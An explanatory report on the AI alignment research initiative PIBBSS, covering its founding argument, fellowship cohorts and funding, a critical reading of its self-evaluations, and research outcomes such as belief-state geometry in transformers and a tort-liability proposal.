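# PIBBSS: its retrospectives, its self-evaluations and outside criticism of its approach

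## What is PIBBSS, and what did it set out to test?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. The reference entry *Alignment* divides it into a normative question (what people want from a system, individually or together) and a technical one (how to make a system act on it). Much of the research happens outside universities, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes its move to AI companies and to non-profits that have more money than universities and can act faster. A neuroscientist or legal scholar who might contribute has little contact with the field and little professional reason to seek it.

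PIBBSS, short for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, is a research initiative founded in 2021 by Nora Ammann and a researcher known as TJ. *PIBBSS* (Ammann, 2022) describes its aim as helping to transfer knowledge to AI alignment from fields that study intelligent behaviour in natural systems. Those fields range from brain science, evolutionary biology and statistical physics to economics, law and the philosophy of science. The organisation has since renamed itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but keeps the old name for its fellowship.

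The fellowship, PIBBSS's main programme, has run since 2022. Each fellow works for about three months on one project with a mentor, an experienced AI safety researcher. Nešić and Ammann's *Retrospective* describes the typical fellow as having a doctorate or a postdoctoral post. The first cohort had 20 fellows and 14 mentors. The fellows spent six weeks in a reading group on AI risk before the summer began, then met at two retreats, near Oxford and near Prague. They received a stipend of $3,000 a month. In January 2024 PIBBSS announced a second programme, which funds affiliates for six months or more to pursue their own research.

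PIBBSS also runs workshops, including a five-day one in March 2024 that brought together physicists who study information and AI safety researchers. It told donors on the funding site Manifund that, by about the start of 2025, it had supported roughly 50 fellows, had six affiliates and had organised more than 15 events. It put the cost of one more fellow at about $30,000 and of supporting an affiliate for six months at about $50,000.

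Alignment researchers disagree about what to study, and this report refers to three of the options. Prosaic alignment is work on systems built with current machine-learning methods, for instance training a language model on people's ratings of its answers. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its outputs. Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what agents, goals and optimisation are, and it doesn't have to involve any existing AI system.

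PIBBSS told its donors that it differed from all of these. It agreed with the theorists that safety guarantees need new concepts, but it expected experiments on current models to help develop those concepts. It liked the quick experiments of prosaic research but not the machine-learning habit of chasing benchmark scores. It also thought interpretability researchers did too little to rule out spurious patterns. PIBBSS had started from a broader argument and took this position around the time of its 2024 turn towards empirical work.

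### The founding argument

A medical researcher can test a drug, see it fail and try another. Alignment researchers worry most about systems that nobody has built yet, so they can only partly rely on this cycle of trial and correction. Ammann called this the problem of epistemic access, and in August 2022 she described three ways of coping with it:

- Researchers can experiment on today's machine-learning systems and hope that the lessons hold for later ones.
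- They can reason about idealised agents, such as a perfectly rational decision-maker, though they then have little data to check themselves against.
- They can study intelligence where it already exists, in natural systems.

PIBBSS set out to study natural systems, an approach Ammann thought was rarer in alignment work than the other two. She wrote this three months before the release of ChatGPT. AI systems have become far more capable since then, so experiments on existing models are now a better guide to dangerous ones than they were in 2022.

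The next premise is that brains, organisms, markets and institutions already have many of the properties that AI developers are trying to produce. They adapt, learn, behave as if they had goals, and often keep working when a part fails. If these properties come from general constraints more than from what a system is made of, findings about one kind of system may hold for another. The case for the first fellowship borrowed an illustration from the zoologist Arik Kershenbaum, who asks what evolution implies about life on other planets. He argues that natural selection constrains what organisms do far more than what they look like, so biologists can say more about how aliens would behave than about how they would look. *The space of systems and the space of maps* similarly argues that nobody knows where dangerous AI would fall among all possible systems, so it is a good bet to look for concepts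 general enough to apply wherever it does.

All this depends on a premise that Ammann called realism about intelligence, meaning that intelligence is an observable natural phenomenon and not just a theoretical construct. For the transfer to work, intelligence must also have principles that hold across cases. If a brain and a neural network reach similar behaviour by unrelated routes, knowledge of the brain will help much less in understanding the network.

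Alignment researchers had borrowed from other sciences before PIBBSS existed. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, for example, compared training to human evolution. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people ended up wanting other things, and training could likewise leave a model with a goal that its developers never chose. Using such a comparison well requires detailed knowledge of both fields. Few alignment researchers have time to learn a second science properly, and few biologists know about alignment or would advance their careers by working on it. The fellowship therefore had an alignment researcher and a scientist from another field work on the same project.

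A sample project from before the first summer illustrates the procedure. It was based on a suggestion by the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit and started from a pattern in ecology. Energy-rich habitats such as tropical rainforests hold many species, many of which feed in fairly simple ways, while energy-poor habitats hold fewer species, several of which are more generally intelligent in how they find food. The project was to check whether this pattern also holds in deserts, mountains and seas, and whether ecologists' existing models of energy flow help to explain it. Alignment researchers were debating whether advanced AI would consist of general agents or of many specialised services, and the remaining question was whether the supply of computing power similarly affects the balance between the two.

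That final question is the risky one, because AI companies differ from natural systems such as rainforests. Ammann and TJ asked researchers to watch for differences between natural systems and AI designs, and they thought that finding where an analogy fails could itself be informative. They also wrote that they were sceptical of interdisciplinary work for its own sake, and that a project needed a particular reason to expect something from the other field.

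The 2022 plan listed ways the program could fail. The new analogies might be shallow and confuse people, a criticism the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had made of forecasts of AI progress based on biology. Telling deep analogies from shallow ones might take so much work that most of the effort would be wasted. The two sides might also misunderstand each other. PIBBSS's main safeguard was to let alignment researchers propose the projects, and to treat a mentor's willingness to spend time on a project as a sign of its value.

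This is a sensible filter for relevance but a poor one for truth, since mentors were backing ideas they already liked. It also leaves out questions that no alignment researcher would think to ask, which are surely part of the reason for inviting outsiders. PIBBSS later had a different emphasis, saying in its Manifund application that it wanted new lines of research from established academics and did not aim to speed up agendas that already had people to lead them.

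### The four expected benefits

Before the first summer, the organisers expected the fellowship to do four things. It would pass insights from the fellow's field to the mentor and, through published work, to other alignment researchers. It would bring talented people into research on alignment or AI governance. It would build connections between alignment and other fields that would make later exchange easier. It would also help the organisers find out whether this kind of research is valuable and whether an organisation can usefully support it. Their list included no targets, so it is not obvious what would count for or against each item.

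The best evidence for the first benefit would be an alignment result that depended on the other discipline and that people outside the programme use. An interpretability paper that its author could have written without any physics is still useful research, but it is not evidence of transfer, meaning the use of another discipline's concept, method or result on an alignment problem. A series of projects that restated familiar alignment ideas in another field's vocabulary and predicted nothing new would be evidence against transfer.

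Alumni jobs are easy to count, but they do not establish counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme. People who apply to an AI safety fellowship may already be on their way into the field. The 2022 selection left a possible comparison group, since 121 people applied, about 40 were invited to interview and 20 took up places. If the interviewed applicants who missed out later entered AI safety about as often as the fellows did, the fellowship did little to bring people into the field.

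In *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), Ryan Kidd argued that PIBBSS was a better place than MATS to develop people who connect fields and spot gaps between them. His reason was that MATS, the ten-week AI safety training programme to which he belongs, picks scholars to fit the preferences of established mentors. Kidd was explaining his own donation, and his argument is a forecast.

The links PIBBSS builds between alignment research and other fields should last after its stipends end. Good signs would be joint papers and conferences that PIBBSS does not pay for, or a professor who has graduate students work on alignment problems. A fellow who leaves neuroscience for an AI company is a recruit, but their former colleagues may know no more about alignment than before.

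A failed programme could still deliver the fourth benefit. If 20 capable researchers looked for useful analogies all summer and found none, other people would want to know, provided that someone recorded what each project tried and where it got stuck in enough detail to tell success from failure. Failure would also be hard to establish, because the organisers described their approach to talent as hits-based, which means that a few large successes are supposed to make up for many ordinary outcomes. Under that expectation, even two or three disappointing years prove very little, so a critic needs either a long record or some agreement in advance about when to stop.

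### Leadership and programmes since 2024

In July 2024, Nora Ammann announced in *New Executive Team and Board* that she was stepping down as director to join the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Lucas Teixeira took over research, and Dušan Nešić stayed in charge of operations, which he had led for about two years. PIBBSS also set up a board made up of Ammann, Tan Zhi Xuan, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Ben Goldhaber and Gabriel Weil. Weil is a former fellow, Tan had been involved from the start, and Gietelink Oldenziel advises on scouting academics. Their familiarity with the organisation helps them advise it but is less useful for independent scrutiny.

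*Apply to the 2025 PIBBSS Summer Research Fellowship* announced a new fellowship track on cooperative AI. The summer 2026 cohort worked in London, with an advertised stipend of $4,000 a month plus help with housing. PrincInt then scheduled its first winter fellowship, for about 20 researchers in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027, with $3,000 a month and free accommodation.

Other programmes are run jointly with mathematicians. The Fields Institute's Centre for Mathematical AI in Toronto advertised two-year postdoctoral posts with PrincInt, at 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year, to develop mathematical foundations for interpretability. Suggested topics include applying renormalisation, a physics technique for describing a system at increasingly coarse scales, to neural networks. The posts depend on the programme finding funding.

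PrincInt also piloted a research residency with Iliad, an organisation that recruits people strong in mathematics, theoretical physics and theoretical computer science. *Announcing* reports that the pilot grew into two London programmes for 2026. The Iliad Intensive is a month-long taught course, and the other programme is a three-month mentored fellowship that Iliad runs with PrincInt. The PIBBSS fellowship still invites ecologists, linguists and political theorists to apply, while the joint programmes draw on a much narrower group that was already closer to machine learning.

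### Funding

The largest confirmed sums come from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that works closely with the foundation Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended $239,000 for the summer fellowship in March 2023, and Good Ventures' *PIBBSS* (2025) records three more grants in April 2025, totalling $1,686,290. The stated goal both times was to find insights relevant to AI safety, but Open Philanthropy placed the grants in its programme for growing the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks, which suggests it was paying for talent at least as much as for results. PrincInt also names the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Cooperative AI Foundation as funders. The Manifund application was for $3 million to cover 18 months, or $1.2 million for a minimal year with ten fellows.

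The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $1,014,000 for PIBBSS from the funder Jaan Tallinn. PIBBSS had already been awarded $20,000 of this as an early grant. The remaining $994,000 was a pledge to match outside donations dollar for dollar up to 30 June 2026, so PIBBSS would receive the full amount only if it raised another $994,000 elsewhere by then.

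Support among the Fund's evaluators was also narrow. The three people on its Freedom track accounted for $1,002,000 of the recommendation, and the six on its Main track for $12,000. The Fund designed its procedure to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, and warns against treating the totals as the group's average opinion.

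## What do PIBBSS's own retrospectives report, and how much can they show?

Most of the public evidence on the fellowship comes from three retrospectives that PIBBSS wrote about its 2022, 2023 and 2024 cohorts. It does not appear to have published one on the 2025 or 2026 cohorts. PIBBSS wrote the first mainly for people who run similar programmes and largely left out individual research projects. Nešić and Ammann drew the second, *Retrospective*, from a longer internal report. The third is also shortened, and PIBBSS offers the full version to funders.

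| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Mentors | 14 | 11 | At least 9 |
| Organisers on the research | At least "6–10" fellows made interesting progress | Considerably more exciting than in 2022 | More of it ready to publish than in 2023 |
| Organisers on careers | Significant counterfactual impact on 12 fellows | Better than in 2022, no figure | Individual cases, no figure |
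| Mentors | 8 of 10 called it an equal or better use of their time | Seven favourable quotations | 6 of 8 rated outcomes 7/10 or higher |

The people who ran the fellowship judged the research and careers themselves, and they needed money for the next round. They had already applied for funding when they published the 2022 retrospective, and the 2024 one ends with an appeal to donors.

### The 2022 figures

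PIBBSS gave no criterion for the "interesting progress" it credited to six to ten of its 20 fellows, though that share, 30 to 50 per cent, sounds good for a first attempt. It gave three examples, including work on how brains shape their own rewards and on how well people would resist manipulation by future AI. A stricter judge of the same 20 projects might have counted three and a more generous one 15, and nobody could show that either was wrong. It is also unclear what to compare the figure with, since capable researchers who spend three months on a new problem will often make some interesting progress, whoever runs the programme. Under the organisers' hits-based approach, the share of fellows who did fairly well is also not the most important number.

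The organisers believed that the fellowship had a significant counterfactual impact on 12 fellows, because many of them had little or no earlier contact with AI risk. When they applied, six of the 20 fellows had almost none, ten knew of the subject but not its technical debates, and four knew the technical side. The summer probably taught most fellows a good deal. But PIBBSS has not reported what became of the applicants it interviewed who did not join, so nobody can compare their careers with those of the fellows. PIBBSS did say that it was largely too early to tell whether fellows would stay in the field.

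The mentor survey is better evidence, because mentors know what else they could have done with the time. Of the ten who answered, six thought the fellowship a better use of it and two thought it equally good. Even if the four who didn't answer all regretted taking part, eight of 14 mentors, or 57 per cent, would still have thought it at least as good a use of their time. The survey is fairly solid evidence about mentors' experience but weaker evidence about the research, because mentors also valued meeting collaborators and developing their own thinking, and they could get both from a project that was of no use to anyone else.

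### Admitted failures and later changes

PIBBSS was fairly open about what went wrong in 2022. The main problem was that fellows produced too little that other people could read. The organisers partly blamed academic incentives, which led fellows to aim for papers when a forum post would have brought their ideas into discussion sooner.

In 2023 fellows therefore had to submit three project reports, at the start, middle and end of the summer. Each set out the project's goal, the plan, how the work was supposed to reduce risk, how it might fail, and the progress so far. The programme closed with a public symposium that drew about 170 visitors. *Retrospective* has an entry for each of the 18 fellows, including one who submitted no written work. The 2024 list links to recorded talks for 11 of the 12 fellows and to written research for four. Outsiders can see far more of the fellowship's work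 than after the first summer.

It is harder to say what caused the improvement, because PIBBSS changed several other things at the same time:

- **Experience.** Fellows with little research experience had struggled in 2022. The 2023 cohort had about three more years of it on average, and the 2024 cohort was more senior again.
- **Shared space.** In 2022 fellows could choose whether to work from an office in Prague. The 2023 cohort spent six weeks there together, and the 2024 cohort spent three months at LISA, a base for AI safety researchers in London.
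- **Type of project.** More of the 2024 projects dealt with existing machine-learning systems.

The type of project may greatly affect how much publishable work a fellowship produces. *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* describes a much smaller programme in agent foundations, whose four fellows also had about three months. They wrote four explanatory posts and two with small original results, but no papers. The programme's leader thought that the fellows had spent most of their time learning the subject, and that comparable projects that lead to papers, including some at PIBBSS, usually centre on an experiment or are led by an established researcher. So PIBBSS could have obtained more publishable work just by admitting more senior people with more experimental projects, even if the three reports had no effect. The Dovetail account also suggests that the thin output of 2022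 was partly due to the format rather than to poor management.

PIBBSS has been less consistent about academic incentives. It had planned to be more careful about admitting people with competing obligations, yet the typical fellow of 2023 was a late-stage doctoral student or a postdoc, who has strong reasons to want papers. By 2024 PIBBSS was presenting a conference acceptance and work close to publication as successes, although two years earlier it had blamed this kind of output for delays. Treating publications as successes may well be the better policy, since conference reviewers have no stake in the fellowship.

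Recruitment from the theoretical social sciences, such as legal theory, political theory and institutional economics, has improved least. In 2022, PIBBSS called its weak outreach to these fields a missed opportunity. Most fellows in 2023 still worked on natural systems, and Nešić and Ammann explained that they had been more successful with researchers in neuroscience, dynamical systems, natural philosophy and evolutionary theory. The law professor Gabriel Weil was an exception. The 2024 list includes a project on cultural evolution and cooperation among language models, but nothing on law or political institutions.

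Two people staffed the 2023 fellowship, working the equivalent of one and a half full-time jobs between them. In 2024 PIBBSS hired Clem von Stengel to direct the fellowship, and some fellows especially valued the extra events that von Stengel organised with researchers in London. Feedback that year also included requests for a more cohesive cohort, more technical help with experiments and more structured support after the fellowship. The weak cohesion is a little surprising, because that year's shared residency was the longest so far. One possible reason is that PIBBSS had cut the closing retreat to save money. It later admitted that it had underestimated the value of a clear ending.

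Some alumni could already continue through the affiliate programme, which grew out of an idea in the 2022 retrospective. Some 2023 fellows joined it, but it is too small to support a whole cohort. PIBBSS promised better support for fellows from 2025 onwards, but without a later retrospective, outsiders can't tell whether they got it.

### Comparing one year with the next

No outcome measure has figures in more than one of the three retrospectives, so they can't show a trend. The closest to a repeated measure is whether mentoring was worth the time. In 2022, six of ten mentors said it was better than what they would otherwise have done. In 2024, PIBBSS reported that "the majority" found it more useful than their typical work, which could mean five of nine mentors or eight of nine.

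The numbers are also very small. Six of eight mentors, or 75 per cent, gave the 2024 outcomes at least 7/10. If one of the six had given a 6, the share would have been 63 per cent. The eight were not a random sample of possible mentors, but even if they had been, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be roughly 35 to 97 per cent. PIBBSS also reported that eight of nine mentors were "pretty likely" or "somewhat likely" to want to mentor again, a figure that combines enthusiastic and lukewarm mentors.

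There are no survey figures for 2023. Nešić and Ammann anonymously quoted four fellows and seven mentors from the final survey, and all 11 quotations were favourable. Some are informative, such as one fellow's estimate of about ten new actual or potential collaborators and one mentor's account of learning two theorems from a fellow. But the organisers chose the quotations, so they show that some people had a very good summer but not how many.

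Another quotation is a mentor's forecast that a fellow had a 20 per cent chance of clearly surpassing everyone else in AI alignment. PIBBSS later used the remark in its appeal on Manifund, naming the mentor as the alignment researcher Abram Demski and the fellow as Martín Soto. The forecast is remarkable praise and fits a programme looking for rare successes, but it also means Demski thought Soto probably would not surpass everyone else.

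Ammann was more critical outside the retrospectives. The 2023 retrospective, which she co-wrote, expresses excitement about the fellowship "both in absolute terms and relative to the first iteration". After stepping down as director, she wrote in a comment on *Why I funded PIBBSS* that two years in she "wasn't entirely happy with our concrete research outputs". The two statements are compatible, since a second summer can be much better than the first and still disappoint. But someone who read only the retrospective would have got a more favorable picture than Ammann's own.

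### Counting alumni

In early 2026, PrincInt's home page advertised 73 alumni "placed in government, AI safety labs, and universities". In its call for the Cape Town fellowship, PIBBSS (2026) wrote that "over 73 alumni" had gone on to such roles or to independent research. Neither page gives the total number of alumni.

The published cohort sizes allow a rough check of the figure of 73. The first three cohorts add up to 50 fellows, which matches the figure of about 50 that PIBBSS gave its donors around the start of 2025. Even if all 50 had found such roles, another 23 people would have to come from the 2025 cohort or from other programmes. PIBBSS's main budget for that period allowed for 20 fellows, which would bring the total to about 70. So unless the 2025 cohort was much larger than planned, or the count includes many affiliates and residents, 73 looks more like a count of nearly everyone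 who had finished than of only those who found such roles. The later announcement mentions another cohort, in London in summer 2026, but the number had hardly changed.

"Placed" is also a doubtful word for many of these people. PIBBSS recruits doctoral students, postdocs and professors, most of whom would have had university posts or independent research without the fellowship. Weil was already an assistant professor of law when he became a fellow, and he still is one. He credits PIBBSS with giving him his start in AI safety, so the fellowship may have mattered a great deal to him, but a count of alumni at universities would include him either way. It would be more useful to report, for each cohort, how many fellows were working on AI safety a year later and how many of those had been doing so before the fellowship.

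### Missing outputs and private reports

When PIBBSS posted the 2022 retrospective on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, a reader asked why it had not linked to the three projects it praised. Another reader guessed that there was nothing to link to yet. The organisers replied that they had not meant to discuss individual projects, and that much of the work was still unpublished. Some teams had submitted papers, while others wanted to develop their ideas further or check that publication would do no harm. Some of the work mainly informed the mentor's own research. PIBBSS preferred to let fellows and mentors decide whether and when to publish.

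These reasons are believable, and later events partly support them. One 2022 project, on intrinsic motivation in learning systems, became a paper at the cognitive science conference CogSci in 2024. But one team had already posted updates on the Alignment Forum, and PIBBSS linked to them only in its reply. Readers of the retrospective therefore had almost no evidence for checking the claim that six to ten fellows had made interesting progress.

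The organisers also offered to discuss a more detailed evaluation report with any project evaluator, subject to limits on sharing it. Counting the 2023 internal report and the full 2024 version, there are now three years for which PIBBSS has kept its fuller assessment private. It has good reasons to keep frank comments about individual fellows confidential, but those reasons don't apply to anonymised survey results. PIBBSS could publish every question it asked and the number of people who answered.

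Ryan Kidd of MATS, who donated $25,000, wrote in *Why I funded PIBBSS* that he had not examined how PIBBSS chose its fellows. He was not confident that the process was as good as it could be, partly because MATS had found selection so hard. He urged PIBBSS to publish its methods for selecting applicants and prioritising research, and to ask for feedback on them. Von Stengel agreed that this was important and that PIBBSS did not do it very well. Von Stengel also wanted people from outside AI safety to take part, and thought the lack of a venue devoted to this kind of basic research was holding that back.

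Nešić replied by describing the selection process. People who know PIBBSS well, including board members, alumni and former mentors, read CVs and letters. Applicants who pass that stage do trial work, such as writing a research proposal, and then go through interviews and mentor matching. As the fellowship became more popular, PIBBSS raised its standards, so the number passing the first stage stayed the same for two years. PIBBSS found affiliates mostly through personal recommendations, but also held a few limited public rounds. Nešić thought the system worked at the current scale but would need to become more robust if the fellowship grew.

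Nešić answered part of Kidd's request. He explained who reads the applications and in what order, but not what makes one proposal better than another, and he gave no evidence that the readers' scores predict good research. The readers he described are all close to PIBBSS, which limits their independence, as it does the board's. On priorities, he pointed to Horizon Scanning, a new internal project that was to report on research agendas and find promising academics.

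### Assessments by funders

Funders have published very little about the fellowship's results. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures state the purpose of their grants but don't assess what earlier cohorts achieved. The Long-Term Future Fund listed a $305,000 grant for the fellowship, evaluated by Evan Hubinger, in its December 2021 recommendations, but that was before the first cohort began.

On Manifund, the judgement about quality ultimately relied on PIBBSS itself. Austin Chen approved the project for the site and wrote that he was generally deferring to Kidd. Kidd wrote that he did not really know how to evaluate speculative basic research and would rather defer to experts, and that PIBBSS seemed well placed to provide that expertise. Gavin Leech, who disclosed that he had once volunteered on PIBBSS's admissions team, commented that impressive newcomers to AI safety quite often turned out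 to have entered the field through PIBBSS. His impression is some evidence of PIBBSS's value, but he would not notice the alumni who left the field.

The most independent verdict comes from Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, a guide for donors. He had recently evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports PIBBSS. He saw "some hits" and was especially impressed by Weil, but noted that PIBBSS had made many attempts and that he would have liked bigger successes by then. He gave PIBBSS his lowest confidence rating, though he described even that as high praise because most organisations would not make his list. He also warned that he had lacked the time to investigate applications seriously and had given talent programmes low priority.

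After seeing a breakdown of where alumni went, Mowshowitz concluded that most of them found positions that needed no further support, largely because they were already fairly senior. He thought this made PIBBSS a better bet than many similar programmes. This is an advantage for donors, who do not have to keep funding the same people. But the alumni's seniority also means that much of the placement record reflects whom PIBBSS admits.

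## Does knowledge from other sciences carry over to AI alignment?

An appendix to PIBBSS's 2022 retrospective compares how projects in different research areas went during the programme's first summer. Nine projects dealt with agent foundations, complex systems or digital minds (a label that covers brain-inspired AI and the moral status of AI systems), and about half of them gained what the organisers called research momentum. Five others tried to apply ideas from fields such as cognitive science, evolutionary biology and statistical mechanics to the foundations of prosaic alignment. These five had more varied results and excited their mentors less, and those that went well tended to have fellows who already knew machine learning.

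The organisers attributed the difference to vocabulary. A philosopher who studies decision theory already asks much the same questions as an alignment researcher in agent foundations, so the two can work together from the start. The prosaic projects required new concepts to connect the fellow's field with the details of machine learning. PIBBSS gave evolutionary theory as an example. It thought that biologists could not yet use the theory to explain particular phenomena in deep learning, because nobody had worked out in enough detail which parts of evolution correspond to which parts of deep learning.

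This is a plausible diagnosis, but five projects are very few, and PIBBSS gave no success rate for them to compare with the other group's rate of one half. The conceptual projects' results are also less impressive than they look, because a decision theorist who makes progress on decision theory transfers hardly any knowledge between fields. PIBBSS described its role in those areas as a gentle push towards questions that matter for alignment, and it accepted that most of the benefit to safety would be indirect. The prosaic projects, which struggled, were the better test of the founding idea.

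In survey comments that Nešić and Ammann published, a fellow from the next cohort similarly reported learning that methods from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one" and that some may be of no use for interpretability. The fellow still thought that some regularities of biological networks might also hold in artificial ones, and saw promise in the neuroscience approach of studying the geometry of activity across whole populations of neurons.

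### A prediction from the physics of information

The clearest success in PIBBSS's record is also about geometry. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) draws on computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies what it takes to predict a random process. The paper uses it to work out what a neural network should represent internally if it predicts well. Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, was a PIBBSS affiliate at the time.

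Their training data came from hidden Markov processes. Such a process is in one of several states that an observer can't see. At each step it moves to another state or stays where it is, with fixed probabilities, and emits a visible symbol that gives a clue to the state.

The main example, called Mess3, has three states and emits the letters A, B and C. At each step it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits its new state's own letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075. An observer who knows these rules can hold a belief about the state, which is a list of three probabilities. Call the current belief η, and let T(x) be the matrix that gives the probability of each move together with the letter x. Bayes' rule then gives the new belief:

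η′ = η T(x) ÷ (the sum of the entries of η T(x))

Suppose the observer starts with no information, so that each state has probability 1/3, and then sees an A. The belief becomes 0.85 for state A and 0.075 for each of the others. If the next letter is B, the calculation goes like this:

| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after the first letter | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| After allowing for a possible move | 0.773 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
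| Multiplied by the chance of emitting B | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.009 |
| Divided by the total, 0.163 | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

The observer now leans towards state B but is far from sure. A second A would instead have raised the probability of state A to about 0.97.

Because the three probabilities add up to one, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. Each new letter squeezes the triangle into a smaller, distorted copy of itself, and the next letter squeezes that copy again. The beliefs an observer can reach therefore form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

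Shai and colleagues predicted that a network trained only to guess the next letter would contain this fractal. Two histories can give the same odds for the next letter but different odds for later ones, so a network that didn't distinguish between them would eventually predict worse.

To test this, they trained a small four-layer transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, on the letters alone. For every input, they recorded the 64 numbers in the network's final layer. They then used linear regression to find the weighted sums of those numbers that came closest to the correct beliefs. The resulting points reproduced the fractal. The pattern held when they fitted the regression on 20 per cent of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression alone did not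 produce the fractal.

The fractal can't show that the network keeps information beyond its next prediction, because in Mess3 the belief and the next-letter probabilities carry exactly the same information, and the network has to compute those probabilities anyway. The second process is a better test. It emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 distinct beliefs, many of which imply the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the correct beliefs accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in distances between the network's representations, compared with 31 per cent for distances between next-bit predictions. So this network kept information beyond its next prediction, although the researchers found the full pattern only when they combined all its layers. They did not test whether the network used these representations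 to make its predictions.

### Later tests, including on language models

Shai and the physicist Paul Riechers founded a research organisation, Simplex, to continue the work. One puzzle was how a transformer could approximate Bayesian updating, which goes one symbol at a time, when its attention mechanism looks at all the earlier symbols in parallel. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) derived an approximation that attention can compute, which adds up a separate correction for each earlier symbol. For one version of Mess3, it implies that a symbol's weight should fall to 55 per cent of its previous value with each step further back, and the attention in the trained network closely followed that curve. The same equations explained a different fractal that appears partway through the network.

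Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on tokens that each combined the outputs of five processes running at once. Tracking every combination of states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would take ten. The trained networks used about ten. Early in training, they tended to track the processes separately even when the processes were linked and doing so made their predictions worse.

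*Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026), a paper from Oxford rather than Simplex, repeated the Mess3 experiment with much longer training. The match with the ideal beliefs improved for roughly the first 30 million steps. In the one network that ran for 100 million, the match later got worse and began to level off. Computational mechanics describes an ideal predictor, but a transformer of finite size can't compute the exact beliefs, so it may settle on a close approximation instead.

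Two papers from 2026 looked at large language models. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026), who had support from Simplex, searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for similar structures while it processed ordinary web text. Nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text, so Levinson had to find candidates first. A candidate passed the test if a position inside its triangle or similar shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Five of 13 candidates passed in at least one version of the test, and none of three randomly assembled groups did. But when Levinson pushed the model's activations towards a chosen corner, the random groups scored about as well as most of the candidates. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

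*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence from a more artificial task. The researchers gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes. They designed 30 of the processes themselves, so those 30 are unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. Once a model had processed enough letters, linear regression could recover the correct beliefs from its activations. The best fit for each combination of model and process ranged from 0.83 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. When the researchers replaced a model's belief with a different one, its predictions shifted to match. This partly answers whether networks use these representations, which the 2024 experiment left open.

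The result has several limits. The team chose fairly predictable processes with distinctive geometry. The models usually predicted only about as well as a rule based on the last three to five letters. Since a belief includes the next-letter probabilities, replacing it changes those too, so nobody knows whether the belief's other information affects later predictions.

A larger gap for safety is that computational mechanics makes no prediction about how a network generalises to sequences held out of its training, as *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes via a context-invariant mechanism* (2026) points out. This matters because alignment researchers worry most about how models will behave in new situations. Simplex has said it wants to study generalisation next. A reader of the same update asked whether this kind of basic research would help AI capabilities more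 than safety, which is a fair question about any theory of how networks work.

None of these papers describes a developer using belief geometry to check a model or make it safer. But the research has attracted support from outside PIBBSS, including a grant from the UK AI Security Institute to the Balcells project.

Physics was essential here, since the update rule and the predicted shape both come from computational mechanics. PIBBSS deserves less credit, because Shai had begun the project on another grant and Riechers spent part of it at MATS. PIBBSS then supported Shai as an affiliate, its research lead Lucas Teixeira co-wrote the paper, and it helped run a hackathon on the subject. Ammann considered this a great example of how PIBBSS can help an idea mature, but added in her comment on *Why I funded PIBBSS* that the ideas "were already relatively mature". PIBBSS probably sped up a transfer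 that was already under way. The case also provides little evidence about the fellowship, because Shai came through the longer affiliate programme.

### Making AI companies pay for risks they can't insure

Gabriel Weil's proposal from the 2023 fellowship relies on tort law, which makes people pay for harm they cause, and has two main elements. Under strict liability, an AI developer would have to pay for harm from its system even if nobody could prove it had been careless. Punitive damages, which come on top of compensation, would cover uninsurable risks, meaning disasters too large for any company or insurer to pay for afterwards.

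An example shows why the second element matters. Suppose a company's system has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $10 million accident and a one in a million chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $100,000 from the accident and $1 million from the disaster. But the disaster would bankrupt the company before it had paid in full, so ordinary liability gives it little reason to reduce the larger risk. If courts added $100 million in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happened, the company's expected bill would rise by $1 million, giving it a reason to reduce both risks.

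The weak point is the one-in-a-million estimate. If the true chance were one in ten million, the right penalty would be a tenth as large, and courts have no good way to tell which estimate is correct. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so judges or legislators would have to change that rule.

PIBBSS told donors that the proposal had received positive reviews from the AI safety community and coverage in Vox, and Ryan Kidd named it as a highlight of PIBBSS's record. The results that PIBBSS listed for donors in early 2025 did not include any statute or court ruling based on the idea.

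Weil's work drew almost entirely on law. AI developers are companies, and tort law already applies to companies, so Weil did not need an analogy between natural and artificial intelligence. The work is a good reason to invite lawyers into AI safety, but it does not test PIBBSS's founding claim that intelligent systems share principles. PIBBSS has a better claim to credit for this work than for Shai's, because Weil did the initial work during the fellowship.

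### Features that occur together

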